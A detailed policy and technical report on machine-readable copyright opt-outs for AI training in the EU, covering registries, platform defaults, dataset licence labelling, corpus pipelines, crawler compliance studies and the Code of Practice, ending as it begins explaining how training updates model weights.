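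By then CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot, was already running a registry of the opposite kind, which lists works that are in the public domain or openly licensed. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* reports that CommonsDB registered almost 6.5 million works in 18 months, against a target of five million. Each entry combines an ISCC with a rights statement, a timestamp and a signature linked to an internet domain. The library could register its scan of the Victorian text there, and a developer would learn more from that entry than from the absence of an opt-out.

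Keller and Posth (2026), who led the project, argue in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* that registries of this sort work at scale. They say Europe should have many of them, each close to the people who know the works, with a shared protocol so that a developer can query them all at once. The pilot shows that the software can handle millions of entries, but it is weaker evidence about opt-outs. A museum that declares a seventeenth-century print free to use has little reason to lie and few rivals to dispute it, whereas a registry of opt-outs would attract false claims, and its users would include companies that might prefer not to find a match. The pilot's several million entries are also few compared with the billions of files in a training corpus.

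OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office, reports that the Commission has said it will consider next steps together with the work of the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). In May the EUIPO had published its own study, which proposed connecting existing copyright databases and leaving each provider in charge of its own records. Keller and Posth want the EUIPO to set the standards, certify registries and run the layer that combines them. Meanwhile, the Commission opened a wider consultation on copyright, including AI, which ran until 3 November.

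Neither study settled who should govern the registries. This matters when two people register the same code, because a fingerprint can show that their files match but not which of them had the right to opt out.

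## Who is entitled to make the claim

When two people register an opt-out for the same file, somebody has to decide which of them was entitled to do so. Rust and Bide call this the "Who says?" question. They wanted every item of metadata to identify its author securely and to give other people a way to check the claim. Rights signals on the web rarely do either. A line in a robots.txt file doesn't name its author, who may have no rights in anything on the site.

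### Five parties around one novel

Five kinds of parties might attach a statement about AI training to the translated novel. The rightholders are the author and the translator, who can reserve any rights they have not signed away. The London publisher is a licensee and can reserve only the rights its contracts cover, which may not include training. The newspaper is a website owner with permission to publish a 2,000-word excerpt, but it probably has no authority over what others do with that excerpt. The company that hosts the newspaper's site is a platform, and its software may generate the robots.txt file even though it has no contract with the author. The person or organisation that put the pirated copy into a training dataset is a compiler, which has no rights in the novel but chooses the licence label that later developers read.

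An indecs record would give these parties different roles, whereas a crawler can identify only a domain. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, notes that the IETF's idea of an AI "preference" covers "contentholders" as well as rightholders. Keller is more critical of RSL (Really Simple Licensing), a format from 2025 in which sites state licence terms and prices for crawlers. Its backers are mostly American publishers and companies that deliver web traffic, and Keller thinks they confuse copyright with control over access. A newspaper can refuse to serve a page to a crawler, but that does not entitle it to reserve the author's right in the excerpt.

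### Who writes the opt-outs on the web

Lawenda has made the only large attempt to find out who sets these signals. The study took every domain that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September 2026 for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, added some Polish domains from other sources, and crawled them all in October. It received responses from 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if it had a TDMRep reservation, blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, carried a tag or line refusing AI training, or refused in plain language in one of a few standard files. A ban on all crawlers did not count, because it is not specific to AI.

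Lawenda compared the files to work out who had written each signal. Platforms generate robots.txt from templates, so their customers' files look alike. A "vendor default" is an opt-out that a platform or hosting company writes unless the customer changes it. A "vendor option" is one that the customer has to switch on. If a file matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical on two or more sites, Lawenda classed it as shared. The rest were classed as individual files.

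Across the five countries, 45,837 sites (1.33%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% elsewhere. The owners of these sites had only signed up with a platform, and Lawenda calls the result delegated consent. Only 1 to 173 domains per country had a TDMRep file with an opt-out.

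Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. Its default allows search and refuses training, using Content Signals, a robots.txt line that the web infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%. If those shops had no opt-out before, one update more than quadrupled the Czech rate.

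About 60% of the Czech shops on Shoptet carry the platform's default refusal, and 95% of the Polish shops on IdoSell carry a similar one. Few owners refuse when they must do it themselves. Only 0.19% of sites on Squarespace, a website builder, use its setting against AI crawlers, and at most 2.09% of sites behind Cloudflare use its ready-made file. Merchants may agree with the default but would not have bothered to set it themselves, or they may never have seen it. Lawenda's data don't show which, and nobody has yet asked the merchants.

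Individual files make up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but on inspection 43% of these files also looked machine-generated, so they may not reflect a deliberate choice by the site owner. After Lawenda removed trivial differences such as the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites in any country had a file of their own. Even the owners of these sites do not necessarily hold the rights in what they publish, since a shop's photographs, for example, usually come from the manufacturer.

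### What a list from Common Crawl leaves out

Lawenda's five lists are biased. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely gets into the archive, and a list drawn from the archive misses some of the sites it should count. As a check, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's registry, which publishes all 493,505 of its domains. Of the 7,787 that answered, 4.30% opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%).

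| Slovak registry sample | Reachable sites | Opt out | Block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Common Crawl list | 2,010 | 2.94% | 0.35% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 4.78% | 2.75% |

A rate measured from the list is therefore about a third too low. Blocks on CCBot explain the gap, because opt-outs that do not name CCBot are about equally common in both groups. The list also exaggerates the role of platforms. In the random sample, vendor defaults account for 30% of opt-outs and individual files for 47%, while vendor defaults account for 71% on the list. The 78% for the Czech Republic is probably too high for the same reason, but the size of the error is unknown because the Czech registry does not publish its domains.

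Sites missing from Common Crawl's archive have already got most of what they wanted from developers who train only on that archive, but not from developers who run their own crawlers.

The study is also limited to one month, and Lawenda formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data. Lawenda used a language model to check the classification, and it agreed on 299 of 300 sites, but a separate search for missed opt-outs could establish only that the method finds at least 76% of all opt-outs. Some companies block AI crawlers inside their own networks, which leaves no trace in a site's files, so intermediaries may have more influence than the study detects. Some of the signals counted may also not be valid reservations. Among sites that block crawlers by name, 20% to 42% name only one company's crawlers, and in 2024 the Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI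 crawlers insufficient.

News publishers come closer to being rightholders than most site owners do, since they usually acquire the rights in what their staff write, but their pages also carry agency photographs that belong to other people. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 news publishers. Roughly half block at least one of the 63 crawlers on its list, and 38.1% block OpenAI's GPTBot. Of the 194 sites that block GPTBot, 86% also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The rest allow ClaudeBot, either by choice or because someone copied an old list. Only 4% of the 194 have a TDMRep file.

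### Whether a platform's default reserves the right

Article 4 withdraws its permission only from works that "their rightholders" have expressly reserved. A line that refuses AI training is express enough, but it may not come from the rightholder.

The owner does not have to write the signal personally. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, the appeal court in Hamburg, held that an agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's because he had used the agency to exploit his pictures. The Dutch case note *Kneschke/LAION* (2025) records the lower court's passing remark that a licence holder can validly reserve the right. Kneschke lost on other grounds, but together these two points cover the novel's publisher if its contracts are broad enough.

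A platform's default is a harder case, because Kneschke chose an agency to license his photographs, while a merchant chooses Shoptet to run a shop. The argument for the default is that the merchant accepted the platform's terms, the help pages describe the setting, and anyone can change it. Lawyers also commonly judge a declaration by what its recipient could understand from it, and a developer who reads the file cannot see what the merchant was thinking. However, existing merchants received the line in an update, and it is strange to say that people "expressly" reserved a right without knowing it. The argument for the default seems good enough for product descriptions that the merchant wrote. It is much weaker for the manufacturer's photograph beside them, because the manufacturer has no contract with Shoptet and may never have authorised the merchant to reserve anything. The same line could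 therefore be valid for the descriptions but not for the photograph.

Keller notes that Cloudflare's text for Content Signals declares any restriction expressed through them to be an express reservation under Article 4. This helps clarify what the signals mean, but it does not make whoever uses them a rightholder.

A developer who is sued in Germany has the burden of proof, but according to CMS the owner must first set out that a reservation existed. A manufacturer who sues will therefore rely on the merchant's reservation and say that the merchant acted on its behalf. A manufacturer who is happy to be in the training data will say nothing. The developer cannot tell in advance which kind of manufacturer it is dealing with, so it is safest to treat every reservation as valid. This excludes some data that nobody meant to withhold. Lawenda worries about the effect on Czech, Slovak and Hungarian,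 which have less text to begin with, although leaving out descriptions of garden furniture probably does little to weaken a model's command of a language.

Lawenda sets out three options for platforms: keep a default and tell customers about it, ask customers when they sign up, or have no default, in which case most people will never decide. Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains about AI crawlers since July 2025. Asking at sign-up gives the best evidence because the platform can store the answer with a date and the customer's name, which matches the reservation event of the indecs model almost exactly. Customers of a platform that writes no signal have also left the decision to the platform.

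### Licence labels that nobody checked

Dataset compilers tend to mistakenly offer works they have no right to offer. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets and models, uploaders report a dataset's licence themselves.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by Longpre and colleagues, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections back to their sources. Developers use datasets of this kind to fine-tune chatbots. Many had no explicit licence. Others had a label on the hosting site that allowed more than their creators had intended, which Longpre and colleagues call "license laundering".

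Two audits from 2026 trace the licence labels from datasets into the models trained on them and the applications that use those models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any use, provided that anyone who redistributes the material keeps the licence text and copyright notice. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice naming the owner. Among models whose training data had both, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice. By comparison, 74.2% of the applications, which are hosted on GitHub, had complete documentation for their own licences.

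Jewitt and colleagues argue that missing paperwork can put reuse outside the licence. In practice, an owner who entered "MIT" in a form probably meant to grant that licence and would have trouble suing someone who relied on it. The missing copyright notice is the more serious defect here, because the notice identifies who is granting the licence.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one 88.8% of the time. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0 and used by 1,656 applications in the audit, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike terms.

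Licence conditions were the least likely to be kept. When a dataset, its model and the application all had labels, a permissive category was still recorded on the application in 95.1% of cases, and share-alike in 4.7%. Of the 4,849 chains that start from a Wikipedia dataset, 86 kept both of its licence categories.

These figures describe labels and don't show that anyone breached a licence. The share-alike condition may never have applied to the models, in which case leaving it off isn't "laundering". Similarly, an application's author may have meant the label to cover only the application's own code. The sample is also narrow, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The missing licences are harder to explain away, because no one can pass on permission that was never given.

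### How a false label spreads

Suppose someone uploads a thousand pirated novels and selects "MIT" because that is the licence of the script that converted the files. A second person merges this collection with five others, sees that all six have permissive labels and gives the new dataset a single permissive label. A developer searching for permissively licensed text finds the merged set, trains on it and releases the model under Apache-2.0. Everyone after the uploader relied on the existing label in good faith and had no reason to open the files. The label may also stop them from looking for a reservation, since a work under an open licence doesn't seem to need that check.

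Something close to this happened with Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT label. Developers trained models on it, including LLaMA and BloombergGPT, and released them on their own terms. A Danish rights organisation forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, but this changed no labels downstream. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a dataset without a licence led to a model with one. Correcting a few dozen or a few hundred datasets at the source would therefore fix many of these errors, if someone also carried the corrections downstream.

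### What a named claim adds

In an indecs-style record, each of these labels would be an assertion attributed to a named party. A database might hold four such assertions at once for the English text of the novel.

| Claim | Who makes it | Stated certainty | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher controls copying for training in Ireland | London publisher | Probable | Contracts that do not mention training |
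| The author never sold that right | Author's agent | True | The same contracts |
| Nobody may train on the excerpt | Newspaper's hosting company, by default | None | None from the author |
| Anyone may use the text under the MIT licence | Dataset compiler | True | None |

With this table, unlike a bare label, a developer can ignore the compiler, who has no connection with the book, and treat the hosting company's default as weaker evidence than the agent's statement. If the compiler mislabelled a thousand novels, the developer can find every permission that rests on the compiler's word and withdraw them together. Nobody could do this for Books3, because the records further down the chain did not include the label's source.

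The certainty column is the weak part, because software that sorted claims by it would rank the compiler's "true" above the publisher's "probable". A digital signature would confirm only who made each claim. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026), a draft from the Common Crawl Foundation, treats verifiability as separate from whether software can read and interpret a statement. An earlier version, IETF's *Machine Readability* (2026), calls the person making the claim the "declaring party", which is the same role as the asserter in indecs.

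When the metadata holds rival claims side by side, a developer who wants the novel can pick the claim that permits its use. A cautious developer will drop any disputed work, which lets a stranger block the publisher's licensing business by filing a claim. Somebody has to read the contracts and decide between the claims, and Rust and Bide left that to others. They did mention the warrantor, who matters more than other asserters. A publisher that warrants its title in a licence has to compensate the developer if the claim is false, so it has a reason to check its files before signing, while the compiler on Hugging Face gives no warranty.

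### The state of ownership data

All this assumes that the true owner can show ownership, which is often difficult. Music has better records than most industries, with one standard code for songs and another for recordings, but efforts to join the two in a single database have failed. Senftleben's *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing* lists the attempts. Collecting societies in Europe and North America started a joint venture in 2000. The European Commissioner Neelie Kroes set up a working group in 2008 to explore a Global Repertoire Database, but the project ended in 2014. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also tried, without concrete results. In 2020 WIPO opened a service that put a trusted date on a file, but closed it in early 2022. According to a 2020 feasibility study that Senftleben cites, data problems made at least 15% of Slovak, Estonian, Hungarian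 and Dutch works hard to exploit.

Publishers identify products well, but contracts determine who controls training rights, and many were written before AI training was an issue. The problem is worse in photography, where documenting a picture may cost a small agency more than the picture will ever earn.

Estonia and Finland launched the Copyright Infrastructure Task Force (CITF) in 2022 to carry out the recommendations of an EU study, including a neutral framework for rights data built on a limited set of standards (Finnish Government, 2024). Experts from 17 countries now take part, according to a speech at WIPO. The speaker complained that identifiers are so often missing that paying a creator becomes tedious or impossible. CENL's *CITF network emphasises importance of identifiers in the AI era* (2025) announces the task force's first report, a preliminary survey of requirements that puts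 the task force roughly where the indecs project stood in 1999.

Senftleben's proposed European repository of ownership data would draw on both opt-outs and the notices that rightholders send to large sharing platforms, which must block the notified works under Article 17 of the 2019 directive. If both kinds of notice had to follow a standard form, owners would routinely update their data. Senftleben, Margoni and colleagues (2024), in *Music Metadata Mainstreaming and EU Law*, speak of an outright obligation to keep music data current.

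The obvious objection to requiring a title and an owner's name is the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, which is also an objection to registries. Senftleben replies that the ban need not prevent rules that build on existing provisions. That reply works better for Article 17 than for opt-outs, because a platform cannot block a song that nobody has described to it. An opt-out in robots.txt works without a title or an owner's name, so requiring both would add a burden, mostly for the photographers and small labels with the worst data. Pooling the notices would also combine their mistakes. Owners lose nothing by opting out wrongly, and no one is paid to object.

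The one success on Senftleben's list is the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which the US Congress created in 2018 to license songs to streaming services. With help from Apple and Spotify, it built a national database of music rights and opened in January 2021. Songwriters have a reason to correct its records, because a wrong entry can send their royalties to someone else. Rightsholders earn nothing from an opt-out, which suggests that paid training licences would improve ownership data more than any number of opt-outs.

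## Whether developers find the record and act on it

A valid reservation from the right person still has no effect if the developer's software drops it before training. The software that builds a training corpus extracts clean text from messy pages, and it can remove a rights notice along with the other clutter. The notice can be lost at five points between the page and the model, and a fairly simple rule would prevent each loss.

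### Where a corpus loses the rights field

Rights signals are most obviously lost when developers extract text from web pages. The fullest form of Common Crawl's archive keeps each page's code and the header the server sent, so it preserves a TDMRep flag in either place. The plain-text form keeps only the words, as does most of the extraction software that developers run on the fullest form. Robots.txt is a separate file from the page, and Common Crawl archives it too. The developer should read every signal before extracting the text, and store it in the document's record with the page's address and crawl date. The record needs different values for "no signal found" and "nobody looked", because only the first gives a developer any information. Some corpora, such as FineWeb, which Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, already keep the address and crawl date of every document but nothing about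 rights.

Removing duplicates can destroy a signal that the developer already has. Suppose a crawl collects the newspaper's excerpt from the translated novel, with a refusal of training in the newspaper's robots.txt, and the same 2,000 words from a blog with no signal. If the software keeps only the blog's copy, the refusal is lost. The developer should combine the signals from all the copies before deleting any, and attach the combined list to the copy that stays.

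It is less obvious how to handle conflicting signals in a pooled list. Dropping a text if any copy carries a reservation would protect the novel, but it would also remove the scanned Victorian book because of one library's blanket refusal, even though forty other websites offer it freely. Exempting works that a registry such as CommonsDB lists as public domain would deal with that case, but not with a site that copies a blogger's posts and then blocks AI crawlers on its own domain. The pooled list should therefore record where each signal came from, so that a person can later decide which to believe.

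Before training, software joins the fragments of all the documents end to end, cuts the result into sequences of equal length and shuffles them. The last page of the novel may share a sequence with a recipe, and no single rights value fits both. The developer has to finish all rights filtering before this step, and should keep an index of which documents went into which sequence. Without the index, the developer cannot tell a publisher two years later whether the novel was in the corpus. The index takes little storage. A corpus of 15 trillion fragments, with an average of 1,000 per document, contains 15 billion documents. A 16-byte identifier for each takes up 240 gigabytes, which is 0.4% of the 60 terabytes that the fragments take up at four bytes each.

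When people merge datasets, they usually give the result one label, so a thousand pirated novels can end up under an MIT licence. To prevent this, developers should keep the rights field on every document through the merge and never give the merged dataset a more permissive label than its most restrictive part. Documents of unknown status should stay labelled as unknown.

The remaining loss comes from reservations made after the data was collected. The novel's publisher reserved mining on 1 March 2026, so a corpus built in 2025 does not record it. A developer can check again just before each training run, using the stored addresses to find robots.txt files and, if a registry exists, fingerprints to look up the works themselves. Rechecking introduces its own errors. If a domain has changed hands, a recheck will apply the new owner's file to the old owner's articles, and a closed site has no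 file to check. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, describe a related gap, in which a crawler may collect new work before its owner has set any restriction. A recheck before training would catch a restriction that the owner added after the crawl.

### Formats for describing a dataset

An extra column is enough to hold the field within one company. Organisations that pass a corpus between them need a shared format, and the main candidates are two standards from 2024.

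MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its AI benchmarks, publishes Croissant, a format for machine-readable files that accompany and describe datasets. A Croissant file must give a licence for the whole dataset. It also lists the dataset's files and the columns inside them, so a dataset with a reservation column can declare that column. However, Croissant 1.0 has no standard name or values for such a column, so another developer's software could not interpret a "1" in it. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically from what uploaders enter, so the file repeats any wrong licence label.

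SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, began as a way of listing the licences in a piece of software. Version 3 added a profile for datasets, with fields for how the data was collected and processed and whether it contains sensitive personal information. It distinguishes the licence that a supplier declares from the one that the record's creator concludes is correct, and each record names its creator and date, much like an indecs assertion. An auditor of the pirated novels could enter "MIT" as the declared licence and "none" as the concluded one, and readers could see which auditor disagreed with which supplier.

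SPDX can also attach a licence to a whole package, to one file or to a range of bytes within a file, which would let the library separate the new introduction from the Victorian text. But somebody would have to write a separate record for each part, and people usually write one for the whole dataset.

Both formats have a more basic weakness for opt-outs because a licence field records only permission. The field would be empty both for the novel, whose publisher has refused training, and for a blog post whose author has said nothing. Under Article 4, a commercial developer may mine the blog post but not the novel, and can't tell them apart from the licence field.

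### What the Code of Practice requires

The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how providers can meet the AI Act's duty to respect rights reservations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission has confirmed that the legal duty applies to every provider, whether or not it signed.

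Under Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, signatories commit to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, including any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. They also commit to comply with other machine-readable protocols that an international or European standards body has adopted, or that are state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" through a process that the EU organises. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic updates, such as a web feed. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank's answers to a Commission questionnaire, reproduces most of the measure.

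Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret the measure as requiring a company like Google to keep a site in its search results even when the site refuses training. The code only encourages this, which is one reason publishers still worry about refusing.

A larger gap concerns data that third parties collected. The commitment covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run on its behalf. For material crawled by third parties, the measure states only that copyright law still applies. A developer that starts from Common Crawl therefore relies on CCBot, which obeys only the robots.txt rules that apply to it. Lawenda found that, among sites that opt out by blocking AI crawlers by name, 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also block CCBot. These figures are probably somewhat low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl. Still, many owners who have blocked GPTBot have left their pages available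 in an archive that OpenAI or anyone else can download.

### The list of agreed protocols

In December 2025 the Commission began seeking agreement on protocols other than robots.txt. Its questionnaire, open until 23 January 2026, asked about seven candidates from an EUIPO study. An information session and two workshops were to follow, after which the Commission would publish a list. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission would review the list at least every two years and expect providers who had not signed the code to respect it too.

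CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* describes the results as showing strong disagreement. The table compares Open Future's answers with those in Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026). Bitkom is a German association whose members include more than 2,300 digital companies.

| Candidate | Bitkom | Open Future |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Under 3% use; its yes-or-no flag can contradict robots.txt | Little detail, but a clear basis in Article 4; used mainly by news publishers close to its development |
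| C2PA assertions | Fewer than 50 signed images; a signature does not prove ownership | Mature and detailed, but platforms can strip them |
| Spawning's ai.txt | Adds nothing to robots.txt | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Spawning's Do Not Train registry | Outages; no check on who owns a work | Several million entries, but no longer open to the public |
| TDM·AI | Fingerprints give false matches at web scale | Strong design, not yet in use |
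| JPEG Trust | Unfinished, and limited to one image format | No assessment |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Untested and unadopted | No assessment |

The two organisations want different things from copyright law, but they largely agree that hardly anyone uses these protocols. Some of Bitkom's technical objections are weaker than they look. For example, longer fingerprints would remove most of the false matches.

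Rightsholders registered several million works in the Do Not Train registry, but developers who want to respect those choices can no longer look them up. If an owner relied on the registry alone, crawlers cannot find the reservation. This is a good argument for giving such a register to a public body, which is less likely than a start-up to lose interest or run out of money.

Low uptake also reinforces itself. Under Measure 1.3, companies have to read a protocol that no standards body has adopted only if it is already "widely adopted", but owners have little reason to adopt a protocol that companies do not read. By either organisation's account, none of the seven is close to being widely adopted. The Commission could avoid this problem by judging "widely" sector by sector, since the text mentions different cultural sectors, and TDMRep might then qualify for academic publishing.

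The Commission had still not published a list by early December, after the disagreement at the first workshop. The code therefore specifically requires signatories to read only robots.txt and whatever a standards body adopts.

### What each side wants

Rightsholders mostly want recognition for the formats they already use. STM's *EU Commission seeks views on protocols for TDM rights reservation expression* called the consultation an excellent opportunity to win legitimacy for TDMRep. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the Commission to add IPTC metadata to the seven protocols, saying it has carried rights information inside image files for more than 20 years. IPTC's credit and copyright fields are that old, but its data-mining field is much newer. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, pointed out that AI companies had complained that another EU code, on marking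 AI-generated content, asked for more than most of them could do, and that rightsholders had been making the same complaint about opt-outs for years.

Technology companies want to keep using robots.txt and let the IETF extend it. Wham argues that the Commission is not a standards body and should not favour one standard over others. One of Wham's examples is a site whose TDMRep flag reserves rights over all its content while its robots.txt allows GPTBot. A rule that the refusal takes precedence would resolve this conflict.

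A second consultation closed on 25 June 2026 with 432 responses from across the field. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) used a language model to classify them, so its counts are approximate, and Open Future had itself submitted a response. It counted 151 responses, from all sides, that called opt-out signalling broken. Robots.txt had the most endorsements, with 34, followed by TDMRep with 14 and the IETF's work with 13. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, called robots.txt "an unacceptable format for opt-outs due to its inefficiency and opacity". It also opposed a central registry, arguing that it would add paperwork to a procedure that already works badly.

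Many rightsholders no longer want a better opt-out. The Commission received 105 responses asking it to strengthen the opt-out and 72 asking it to take generative AI training out of the mining exception, so that developers would need a licence by default. Meta argued for abolishing owners' right to opt out, although Biga's policy brief, which Meta paid for, defends that right. Civil society groups tend to propose levies. Open Future would replace the opt-out with a levy on the commercial use of models, while Creative Commons would keep the opt-out and add a levy for a fund to support open information.

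### Whether crawlers obey

Creative Commons also told the Commission that companies do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. The evidence for this is much stronger for some kinds of crawler than for others.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study by Liu and colleagues that they later extended, tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. They built two websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and one with a file that disallowed AI crawlers by name. They recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025 and checked IP addresses to confirm each crawler's identity. Seven AI crawlers visited. Six belonged to companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its owner, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

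In November 2024 Liu and colleagues ran a second test, asking AI assistants to open pages on the two sites. The test included the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products, and 23 crawlers behind other companies' assistants. Most assistant crawlers ignored robots.txt. Their operators can argue that fetching one page at a user's request is closer to browsing than to crawling. An assistant also usually visits a page to answer a question, so its visit does not show that the company ignores opt-outs from training.

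Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, worked on a much larger scale. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university over 40 days in early 2025, and identified 130 bots that gave their names. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter. Bots that analyse sites for marketing obeyed most, search engine crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI assistants and crawlers that collect training data fell in between. On the other sites, where the rules stayed the same, some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched robots.txt.

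The figures for AI search crawlers may mostly reflect one company's crawler. Applebot, which is in that group, made 118,258 of the 317,532 visits by known bots. OpenAI's GPTBot made 1,225 and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 684, together 0.6%, so the study provides little evidence about the crawlers most often named in opt-outs. A crawler that rarely fetches robots.txt may be using a stored copy, which the protocol permits for about a day.

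Neither study can count crawlers that disguise themselves. Known bots made about 42% of the visits in Kim and colleagues' data, and the rest came from people and an unknown share of bots posing as ordinary browsers. Violations can also be overcounted, because some apparent ones came from unknown parties using a reputable bot's name. Together, the studies suggest that in 2024 and 2025 the large developers' declared training crawlers generally did what their operators had promised, but that a refusal in robots.txt gives no protection against operators who have made no such promise.

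### What honouring opt-outs costs

Developers would have a reason to ignore reservations if respecting them made models much worse. Owners of the most useful sites are the most likely to refuse. Lawenda reports that in three training corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited in 2024, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains supplying the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

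*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures how respecting opt-outs affects model performance. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text, some on the full data and some on the same data without pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. The difference in test scores, which they call the "data compliance gap", was close to zero for general knowledge. In specialised fields such as biomedicine, leaving out the major publishers lowered the scores. They also continued training models built only on compliant data, using the withheld text, and concluded that developers may gain from adding high-quality copyrighted sources late in training.

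That result fits a licensing market in which a developer trains on unreserved text and then pays medical publishers for theirs. It is weaker evidence about the largest models. A model with 1.5 billion weights needs only a small part of the text on the web, so it can replace lost pages with others as good. A developer that has already used most of the good text available would have fewer substitutes. Owners have also added opt-outs since January 2025, and Shoptet has added them for many Czech and Slovak shops.

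A stricter approach is to train only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of such text from 30 sources. It could include the encyclopedia article and the Victorian novel but not the translated novel. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on text from the corpus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Llama 1's training data included the pirated collection Books3, so the comparison is evidence against the claim that a useful model needs pirated books. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a small model that matches it two years later is still far behind the leading models. Open licences also have conditions, so a corpus with no opted-out works can still contain work by thousands of authors who asked for credit.

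The largest example is Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative, led by two federal universities, released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Several of the researchers who measured the compliance gap worked on it. The team applied sites' January 2025 robots.txt files to crawls from earlier years, so if a site refused AI crawlers in 2025, the team also dropped its pages from earlier crawls, such as those from 2018. This removed roughly 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The larger model did about as well as other models with published training data. Nobody trained a second Apertus on the unfiltered text, so the filter's effect on performance is unknown, but the work shows that a public project can apply opt-outs retroactively to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

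### What outsiders can check

A publisher checking whether a developer obeyed has little evidence beyond its own server log, which shows that a crawler fetched a page but not what the company did with it afterwards. This was enough when a refusal meant "stay away". The four large companies' new signal allows a crawler to fetch a page and forbids only training, so the log entries will be the same whether or not the company obeys. Better identification of bots, which Creative Commons wants the Commission to promote, would stop others from using GPTBot's name but would not show whether a company had used a page for training.

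Owners who sue face the same problem. In the Like Company case, Szpunar saw no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles. Owners cannot easily find such evidence, because a model can learn from an article without repeating it.

The AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents. But Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that in these documents the developer describes its own data filtering, and that the Office would examine the filtering itself only after somebody reported a problem. The public summary of training content has to list only the domains that a developer scraped most, so it does not fill this gap.

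Open corpora are easier to check, though the developers who publish their data are also the ones with the least to hide. Anyone can search the Common Pile for a particular text, and the Apertus team published the code for rebuilding its corpus, so a newspaper could confirm that the filter removed its pages. Outsiders still have to trust that the developer trained the model only on the published corpus.

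Rightsholders want the burden of proof to fall on developers. In the June consultation, 185 responses asked for disclosure of every work used in training, and 13 argued for summaries instead. Several of the main rightsholder groups also want a presumption that a developer who does not disclose its data, or will not cooperate, has used the works in question unless it proves otherwise. The technology industry objects that full lists would reveal trade secrets. An auditor could partly address this objection by confidentially searching the corpus for a publisher's fingerprints and reporting only the matches. The auditor would need the developer's index of documents, and a developer who had kept only shuffled fragments would find it very hard to show that a particular novel was not among them.

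## What training keeps of a work and of its record

Even if a developer keeps each document's source, reservation and licence attached to it through extraction, merging and filtering, that information is lost in training, because training uses only the text.

### Why the weights hold no rights field

Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the program takes a batch of sequences from the corpus, works out how badly the current weights predict them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In its simplest form, the step is:

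```
θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/n) × Σ_i ∇L(x_i, θ_old)

L(x, θ) = − Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t−1), θ)
```

- θ stands for all the weights of the model, before and after the step.
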